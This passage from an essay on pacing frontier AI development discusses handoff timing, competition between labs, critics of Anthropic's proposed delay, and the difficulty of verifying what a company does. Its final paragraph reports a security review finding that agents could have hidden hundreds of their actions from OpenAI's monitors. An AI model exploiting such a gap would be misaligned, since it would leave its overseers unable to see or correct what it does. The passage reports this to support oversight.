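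If a wait did lengthen every interval by its full amount, a one-year lag would cover about five handoffs under the 14-day rule, and the drift remaining in the equation would fall from 18d to about 15d. Under the proposed law, the lag would cover between two and three handoffs, and the remaining drift would fall to between 7d and 10d. The longer wait would also give evaluators time for more serious work. METR's eleven-week study of Anthropic would fit into 90 days, but not into 60 or 14.

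These gains disappear if developers respond by changing more at each handoff. If drift depends on the amount of training, three large handoffs a year could cause as much as six small ones. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* avoids this problem by defining pacing as controlling when anyone in a given jurisdiction develops AI above a specified capability level. Amodei's proposal includes a similar rule, which would block models that cross capability thresholds set by an agency without matching improvements in safety.

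### Competition and verification

A developer that waits alone may fall behind. Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American developers are usually within a few months of one another and seldom lead Chinese developers by more than a year. By his figures, a single company that waited a year would lose any lead it had. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost on Freedom Bunker, which is not a strong source, lists four Gemini 4 models that Google released between mid-October and 18 November, just before Anthropic announced its delay.

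Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* suggests that each developer work out how fast it can safely advance and promise not to go faster, unless keeping the promise would let a demonstrably less cautious competitor get ahead. The exception makes the promise easier to accept but also easier to escape, since every company can probably find a rival it considers less careful.

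Coordination would remove the need for the exception, but Amodei says some forms of it face legal obstacles and need government support. The governments that matter most have shown little interest. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and China responded to the September essay with hostility. Amodei calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He cites the risk that authoritarian states build powerful AI first, the benefits of AI, and his belief that companies can build it safely.

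Critics also distrust the source of the proposal. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition could lead to the worst outcomes, but doubts that the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive called for a slower pace. Others want to go much further than pacing. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would ban AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). A self-interested proposal can still be good, but these suspicions make it more important that someone outside the company can verify what it does.

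Verification is hard even for a single company. Outsiders can see when a model is released, but not which model an automated researcher used on a given night. The exemption for safety research makes verification harder, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can also make it a better researcher. Only someone with access to the company's internal records could judge whether such work followed the rules.

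Even reviewers with access to a system may not have verified that its weaknesses were fixed. In a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems, METR and Redwood Research found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had since patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards. The two organizations had not verified the fixes when they published their findings on 22 October, three weeks after training had resumed, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).
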